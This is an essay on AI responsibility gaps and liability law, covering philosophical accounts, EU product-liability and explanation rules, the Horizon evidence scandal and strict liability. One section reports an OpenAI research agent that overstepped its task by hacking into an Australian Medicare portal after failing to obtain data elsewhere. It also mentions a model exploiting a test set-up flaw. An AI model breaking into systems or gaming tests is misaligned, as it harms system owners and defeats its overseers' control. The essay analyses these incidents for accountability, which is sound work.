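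Peter Königs asks in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?* (2022) when such gaps are supposed to occur and why anyone should worry about them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who know they will escape blame have less incentive to be careful, that victims may be less likely to receive compensation, and that an angry public may look for a scapegoat. The law can deal with part of this by making a company pay without finding anyone morally at fault.

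Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some responsibility gaps will occur but think they need not be a moral problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. In their view, society should reduce the total risk from a technology and minimise the risk to each person. If robots meet the strictest safety standard that is technically feasible, a remaining accident may be nobody's fault, and they consider that acceptable.

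Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that society should not pursue blame at all costs, but they object that the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. Engineers have established standards of reasonable care for bridges, and the dispute is about whether anyone can set such standards for AI. The objection is a good one for new systems, but it weakens as developers learn from failures, which is how engineers developed their standards for bridges.

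John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. Whoever chooses between them may carry a heavy burden, even if the choice was right. Danaher suggests that leaving such choices to a machine could spare people some of this burden. His argument applies only where every option involves a serious moral loss, so it doesn't excuse a company that could have prevented an injury with a speed limiter. People would also still be responsible for choosing the hospital's machine.

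People may also be able to take on responsibility they did not already have. Maximilian Kiener compares this to consent in *Can we Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022). A patient who agrees to surgery changes what the surgeon is allowed to do by saying so. Kiener argues that people can similarly make themselves answerable for harm that an AI system caused, even after it has happened. He rejects an earlier proposal that a military commander should accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This limit is sensible, because volunteering to be punished does not make someone guilty. However, if nobody can find out why a machine acted, whoever takes responsibility can apologize and promise to do better but can only partly explain what happened.

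Kevin Baum, Susanne Mantel, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith try to restore the knowledge condition instead. They argue in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that responsibility for a decision often requires a person who makes it with the system's help, and that this person needs an explanation of the system's recommendation, preferably one that gives reasons. Suppose a program advises a surgeon not to operate. With only that advice, she has little basis for disagreeing. If the program adds that the patient's kidneys are too weak for surgery, she can check the latest blood test and decide for herself, so it is fair to hold her responsible.

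This works only if the stated reason is the one the program actually used. If the program relied on the patient's postcode, the surgeon has checked something irrelevant to the recommendation, although the kidney test may still help her decide well. A person must also have time to decide before anything happens. Matthias dismissed human checking in his cancer example because the program was meant for places with no expert to do it. An AI agent that takes thousands of steps without supervision raises the same difficulty.

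In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology: Old Wine in New Bottles?* (2025), Ann-Katrien Oimann and Fabio Tollon trace much of the disagreement to an older dispute over which comes first, the facts about who is responsible or the practice of responding to people with attitudes such as resentment. Someone who starts from the practice may find it easier to agree with Tigard that it can adapt to new machines, while those who think control and knowledge determine responsibility independently of the practice will find a gap wherever nobody has them.

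### The breach of the Medicare portal

An incident in June 2026 shows how much these distinctions matter in practice. OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), and retrieved both public and non-public data.

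According to OpenAI, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. OpenAI later named four Australian agencies that its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

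Probably nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that this agent would break into this portal. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the breaches were accidental and "not super sophisticated" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). On Matthias's argument, there might be nobody to blame for a break-in that nobody could have predicted.

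But OpenAI had reason to expect this kind of harm. In 2024 it reported that its model o1, given a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start, exploited a mistake in the test set-up to get the answer. The company also had some control over the risk. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the company admitted the model involved in the breach was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of its public products. People made or allowed the decisions to leave those safeguards off and to give the agent a route to real government websites.

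In OpenAI's defence, the task was ordinary research, which often needs the internet, and the earlier incident had taken place inside a hacking exercise. These facts may reduce the company's blame but do not remove it. Matthias argued that learning machines have to make mistakes in the environment where they will work, but an agent in training can make many of its mistakes on copies of websites, where a break-in harms nobody. There is therefore little sign of a culpability gap for the company as a whole. Whether any individual deserves blame is less clear. This is a problem of many hands, because the answer depends on who knew about the missing safeguards and who could have changed them.

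The slow response is easier to judge. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of runs. The company notified Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, 29 days later. It emailed an address meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Another week passed before the prime minister's office and other senior bodies heard about the breach. The model's opacity had nothing to do with the delay. People at OpenAI knew by 12 August what had happened and could have called the agency, so they met both conditions for blame.

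Opacity matters more for moral accountability. OpenAI could describe what the agent did on the server and said the agent had been searching for answers, but this does not explain why it broke in instead of reporting that the data were unavailable. An engineer who had broken into the portal could at least have tried to explain that choice. To explain the agent's choice, investigators would need causal evidence from experiments on the model, not just a plausible story about persistence. So there was probably at least a partial gap in moral accountability.

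For about three months, Australians could not demand an explanation because almost none of them knew about the breach. This public accountability gap arose because OpenAI discovered the breach late and then delayed telling anyone. The gap later narrowed. Kwon apologised and answered questions at the inquiry, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. In November the government published the recommendations of its own review but at first withheld the full report. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Later that month the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request.

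The evidence for an active responsibility gap is strong. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old runs after its agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. Kwon promised more monitoring during training, immediate notice of future breaches and a review of tests going back to November 2025. OpenAI could have adopted most of these sensible measures earlier without understanding its models any better. The Australian government also had duties. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government told departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems. A weakness in the portal does not excuse OpenAI, but the agency was responsible for protecting the data.

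OpenAI's apology resembles Kiener's proposal, since people who did not carry out the break-in made themselves answerable for it. But the proposal is for harms that would otherwise be nobody's responsibility, and OpenAI was already responsible for much of this one. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI said it would "take accountability" partly by helping Australia develop practical ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. This is a form of active responsibility, which may prevent another breach but does not answer for the one that happened.

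Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His government's review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun fits the knowledge condition well, because someone who pulls the trigger without checking may not expect a shot, but people still blame them for not having checked.

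## Legal proof and liability when the cause is hidden

A court can order a company to pay for an injury even if nobody is morally to blame. But an injured person who can't prove what went wrong may get nothing, even if the company was careless. Opacity makes proof harder, so several legislatures and courts have changed, or tried to change, who has to prove what.

### What a claimant has to prove

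A claimant usually has to prove three things:

- fault or defect: the defendant was careless, or the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect
- damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises
- causation: the fault or defect caused the damage

Suppose a hospital photographs a woman's mole and a neural network labels it harmless. The mole is a melanoma, and the cancer has spread by the time a doctor recognises it nine months later. She can use her medical records to prove the damage.

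The defect is harder to prove because even an excellent classifier misses some melanomas, so one wrong answer does not show that the product is defective. The network may have learned to rely on rulers and missed her melanoma because her photograph did not contain one, but she cannot tell this from the word "harmless".

To prove causation, she has to show that the defect produced the wrong label and that the wrong label made her illness worse. Suppose she finds out that the network misses 15% of melanomas photographed without a ruler, and that a sound product would miss 10%. Of every 15 such patients whom the network fails, about ten would have received the wrong label anyway. The chance that the defect made the difference in her case is therefore

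(15 − 10)/15 ≈ 33%

This assumes that a sound product would catch every melanoma the defective one catches. English, Irish and American civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so she would lose. If the network missed 30%, the figure would be 67% and she could win. If the product were a readable program, an expert could find which rule produced her result and would not need these averages. An expert could test a network by adding a ruler to her photograph and running the same version again, but the company may have the only copy.

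A claim can fail on the medical part of causation even when no machine is involved. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), an English doctor carelessly told a patient that a cancerous lump was harmless. The delay in treatment cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected the claim because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment.

### The patient's claim under the old EU rules

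Since 1985, an EU directive has made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

Under that directive, the patient would first face the question of whether software on its own is a product. The definition covers movable things and electricity, and lawyers have disagreed about whether it includes software. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction. The Court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and a software company might argue that a wrong diagnosis is also only wrong advice.

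She would next need evidence. The 1985 directive has no rules on disclosure, so her access to the company's test results depends on national procedure. If she obtained them, a 2015 judgment of the Court of Justice might help her. It allowed courts to treat pacemakers and implanted defibrillators as defective if they belonged to a group with an abnormally high risk of failure, without proof that a particular patient's device had a fault. Statistics about a network's failures might establish a defect in the same way.

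### The same claim under the new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces these rules for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old directive continues to apply to earlier products. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the new rules into national law. If a country misses the deadline, a patient there may have difficulty using the new rules, because people generally cannot rely on a directive directly against a private company.

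Under the new directive, software is a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The patient could ask a court to order the company to disclose evidence once she had enough of her own to make her claim plausible, such as the network's label and the biopsy result. The court would limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and could protect trade secrets. It could also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, so a printout of billions of weights might not be enough.

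If the company failed to disclose the evidence, the court would presume the product was defective. It would also presume a defect if the claimant showed that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage. A missed melanoma is not an obvious malfunction, because good classifiers also miss some melanomas.

Another presumption deals with opacity more directly. The court must presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and states that claimants do not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult.

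This presumption may help less than it seems. A 33% chance of causation is not "likely" in the ordinary sense, so the patient would probably still lose. At 67%, she might already have won in Ireland without any presumption. The presumption should matter more in countries such as Germany, where judges normally require a higher degree of certainty. For many claimants, disclosure may be more useful, because it could provide the figures needed to show that a defect is likely.

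The company could rebut any of these presumptions. For example, it could show that the network still labelled her mole harmless after someone added a ruler to the photograph. It could also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the software was under its control. That defence would probably fail for the ruler problem even if the company never tested photographs without rulers, because such a test would have revealed the defect. Some countries may exclude this defence.

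The directive also deals with part of the problem of many hands. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from either. If her doctor was careless too, that does not reduce what a company owes her. A company remains liable for defects caused by its software updates, or by its failure to provide updates needed for safety.

However, the new rules cover only death, injury, property damage and data loss, with exceptions for professional property and data. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses.

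### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. This could have helped someone who lost a job or a loan because of a badly managed system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

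Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October about whether to bring back AI liability rules. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable in the same way as other manufacturers. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act.

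Neither argument settles the matter. An explosion is good evidence that a charger is defective, whereas a refused loan is not evidence of any defect. The AI Act sets rules for companies and allows authorities to fine them, but it gives victims no right to compensation. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei discussed another difficulty, how to divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a system.

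### What a refused customer must be told

People who suffer no injury may still have a right to an explanation. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested her credit was good.

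The company argued that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against it in 2019. The company gave her nothing more, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the ruling. An expert later advised that she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that produced the same value.

The Court of Justice held that EU data protection law entitles people to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. A company must explain even a complex calculation, and providing a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough.

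For a credit score, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. Being able to say this resembles one of the abilities Beisbart considers necessary for understanding. A company could find the answer by rerunning even an opaque network with different inputs, and might learn, for example, that another €200 of monthly income would have changed the result.

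But a change of postcode might also have been enough, and a company could truthfully mention only income and so hide a more objectionable influence. The judgment limits this risk by requiring that the customer also be able to understand which of her data the company used. This requirement doesn't guarantee that the explanation accurately describes how the system reached its result.

When a company claims that a trade secret justifies withholding information, a data protection authority or a court, rather than the company itself, has to weigh the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

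This right applies to decisions that a machine makes alone. In 2023 the Court had held that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The right does not apply if the lender's staff actually make the decision themselves.

### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that rate people's creditworthiness (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Such systems must automatically record events while they run. Their makers must provide instructions that describe the system's accuracy and limits and help users interpret its output.

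Organisations must keep the logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. In the melanoma case, nine months passed before anyone noticed the mistake. A hospital that kept its logs only for the minimum period would already have deleted the record of which version produced the label.

Article 86 lets a person ask an organisation to explain the main elements of a decision that significantly affected them and the part a high-risk system played in it. Unlike the data protection right, this one applies even if a human made the final decision.

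In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The duties to keep logs and provide instructions are therefore not yet in force.

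It is less clear whether Article 86 has any effect yet. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not postpone it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not apply until the later dates. A lender could reasonably argue that the right has no effect before then.

Most of the Act's general transparency duties already apply, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. One is the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, but knowing that a machine is involved does not explain why it produced a particular answer.

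### Computer evidence and the Horizon convictions

In a criminal trial, the output of an opaque system may be evidence against the accused. The Post Office scandal shows that this can go badly wrong with ordinary software. Horizon, the accounting system in British post offices, was written by people, and engineers at its supplier, Fujitsu, could read the code and kept records of known faults. It was a black box to branch managers and the courts because they could not see those records and the law allowed courts to assume that the system worked.

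The UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains how the rule on computer evidence in England and Wales developed. Under a 1984 law, anyone relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission recommended repeal in 1997, and since 2000 courts have presumed that computers work properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the accused can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working.

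A defendant may need the prosecution's records to cast doubt on the software. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon but had not received all they needed.

In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts without the manager's knowledge. In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned the convictions of Misra and 38 others. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect left the accused to prove that no money was missing.

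Even a program that is nearly always right can be poor evidence in the cases that reach a court. Suppose 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and the software falsely reports a serious shortfall once in 10,000 accounts. That produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 14, half of the managers with a shortfall are innocent, although the software is right 99.99% of the time. Under the presumption, courts treat the software's general reliability as a reason to believe each shortfall.

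The convictions had causes besides the presumption. Many managers pleaded guilty, often to false accounting, so nobody tested the evidence against them at a trial. The Post Office also had a duty, regardless of the presumption, to disclose material that might help the defence. Restoring the 1984 rule would not be enough, because prosecutors could sometimes satisfy it with a witness who knew little about the computer. In one case from the 1990s, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the tills had been working.

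Reform has been slow. The government asked for evidence in early 2025. In February 2026, peers debated an amendment that would have required prosecutors to offer a reasonable demonstration that their hardware and software were reliable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Parallel Parliament also records a version debated in March, which would have abolished the presumption and had courts test computer evidence when someone challenged it. A minister had spoken of bringing the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*, but the presumption remained in place after the March debate.

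The government wants any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. It would also exclude breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result. This exclusion makes sense because it would avoid delaying thousands of routine cases, but it does not follow from the distinction between generated and recorded evidence.

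Neural networks raise another problem for the presumption. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that both the 1984 rule and the presumption are outdated for systems whose outputs are uncertain. A face-recognition network may run exactly as its engineers intended and still pick out the wrong person. A court that presumes the network was "operating correctly" therefore still knows little about whether its answer is true. It also needs to know how often the network is wrong with images like the one in the case.

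Access to the code does not always solve the problem, because a program can be too large to check line by line. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a murder defendant's experts could examine TrueAllele, a program that uses repeated random sampling to estimate whose DNA is in a mixed sample. Its maker had objected that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The code's length is a poor reason to keep it secret, because experts can concentrate on the important parts and run tests.

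### Strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever runs a dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Many countries have such rules for nuclear plants. Product liability is only partly strict, because the claimant still has to prove a defect.

In the United States, the proposed SAFE AI Act would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the final wording did not require proof of carelessness, the owner of a website that an AI agent had broken into would not have to show that anyone could have foreseen the break-in.

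Supporters of strict liability argue that fault-based rules let companies profit from opacity. Suppose a company could spend €1 million on tests that would prevent ten injuries, each causing €200,000 of harm. The tests are worthwhile because they would prevent €2 million of harm. But if patients can prove only one claim in five, the company expects to pay €400,000 and saves money by skipping the tests. If it had to pay for every injury, it would run them. It would also have a reason to find out why its network fails, since it would no longer save money when patients can't prove fault.

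Holding the company liable is also arguably fairer, because it profits from the system and can insure against its failures, while an injured stranger may have had no say in its use.

Opponents worry that strict liability would discourage useful machines. Suppose that, out of 1,000 melanomas, careful doctors miss 150 and a network misses 50. A company liable for every miss would have to compensate 50 patients, even though its network missed 100 fewer melanomas than the doctors. The doctors would owe nothing for their 150 misses because they had taken reasonable care. Hospitals might then keep the more dangerous method because it was cheaper. The law could make the company pay only when a competent doctor would have caught the melanoma, but then courts would again have to investigate each case.

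Under strict liability, victims must still prove causation. The melanoma patient would have to show that earlier treatment would have helped, and the owner of a hacked website would have to find out whose agent broke in. A very large disaster could also cost more than the company owns. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. The Commission did not include this in its 2022 proposals. Insurance and limits make the cost of liability more predictable, but a limit leaves some victims without full compensation.

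The potential for serious harm to people who never agreed to a system's use is a better test for strict liability than opacity alone. Opacity comes in degrees and depends on the observer, and an opaque climate model may endanger nobody. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The case for strict liability is strong for such models because the victims cannot inspect them or choose safer ones. It is weaker for diagnostic software that makes fewer mistakes than doctors, because disclosure and legal presumptions can help patients without making the company pay for every missed melanoma.
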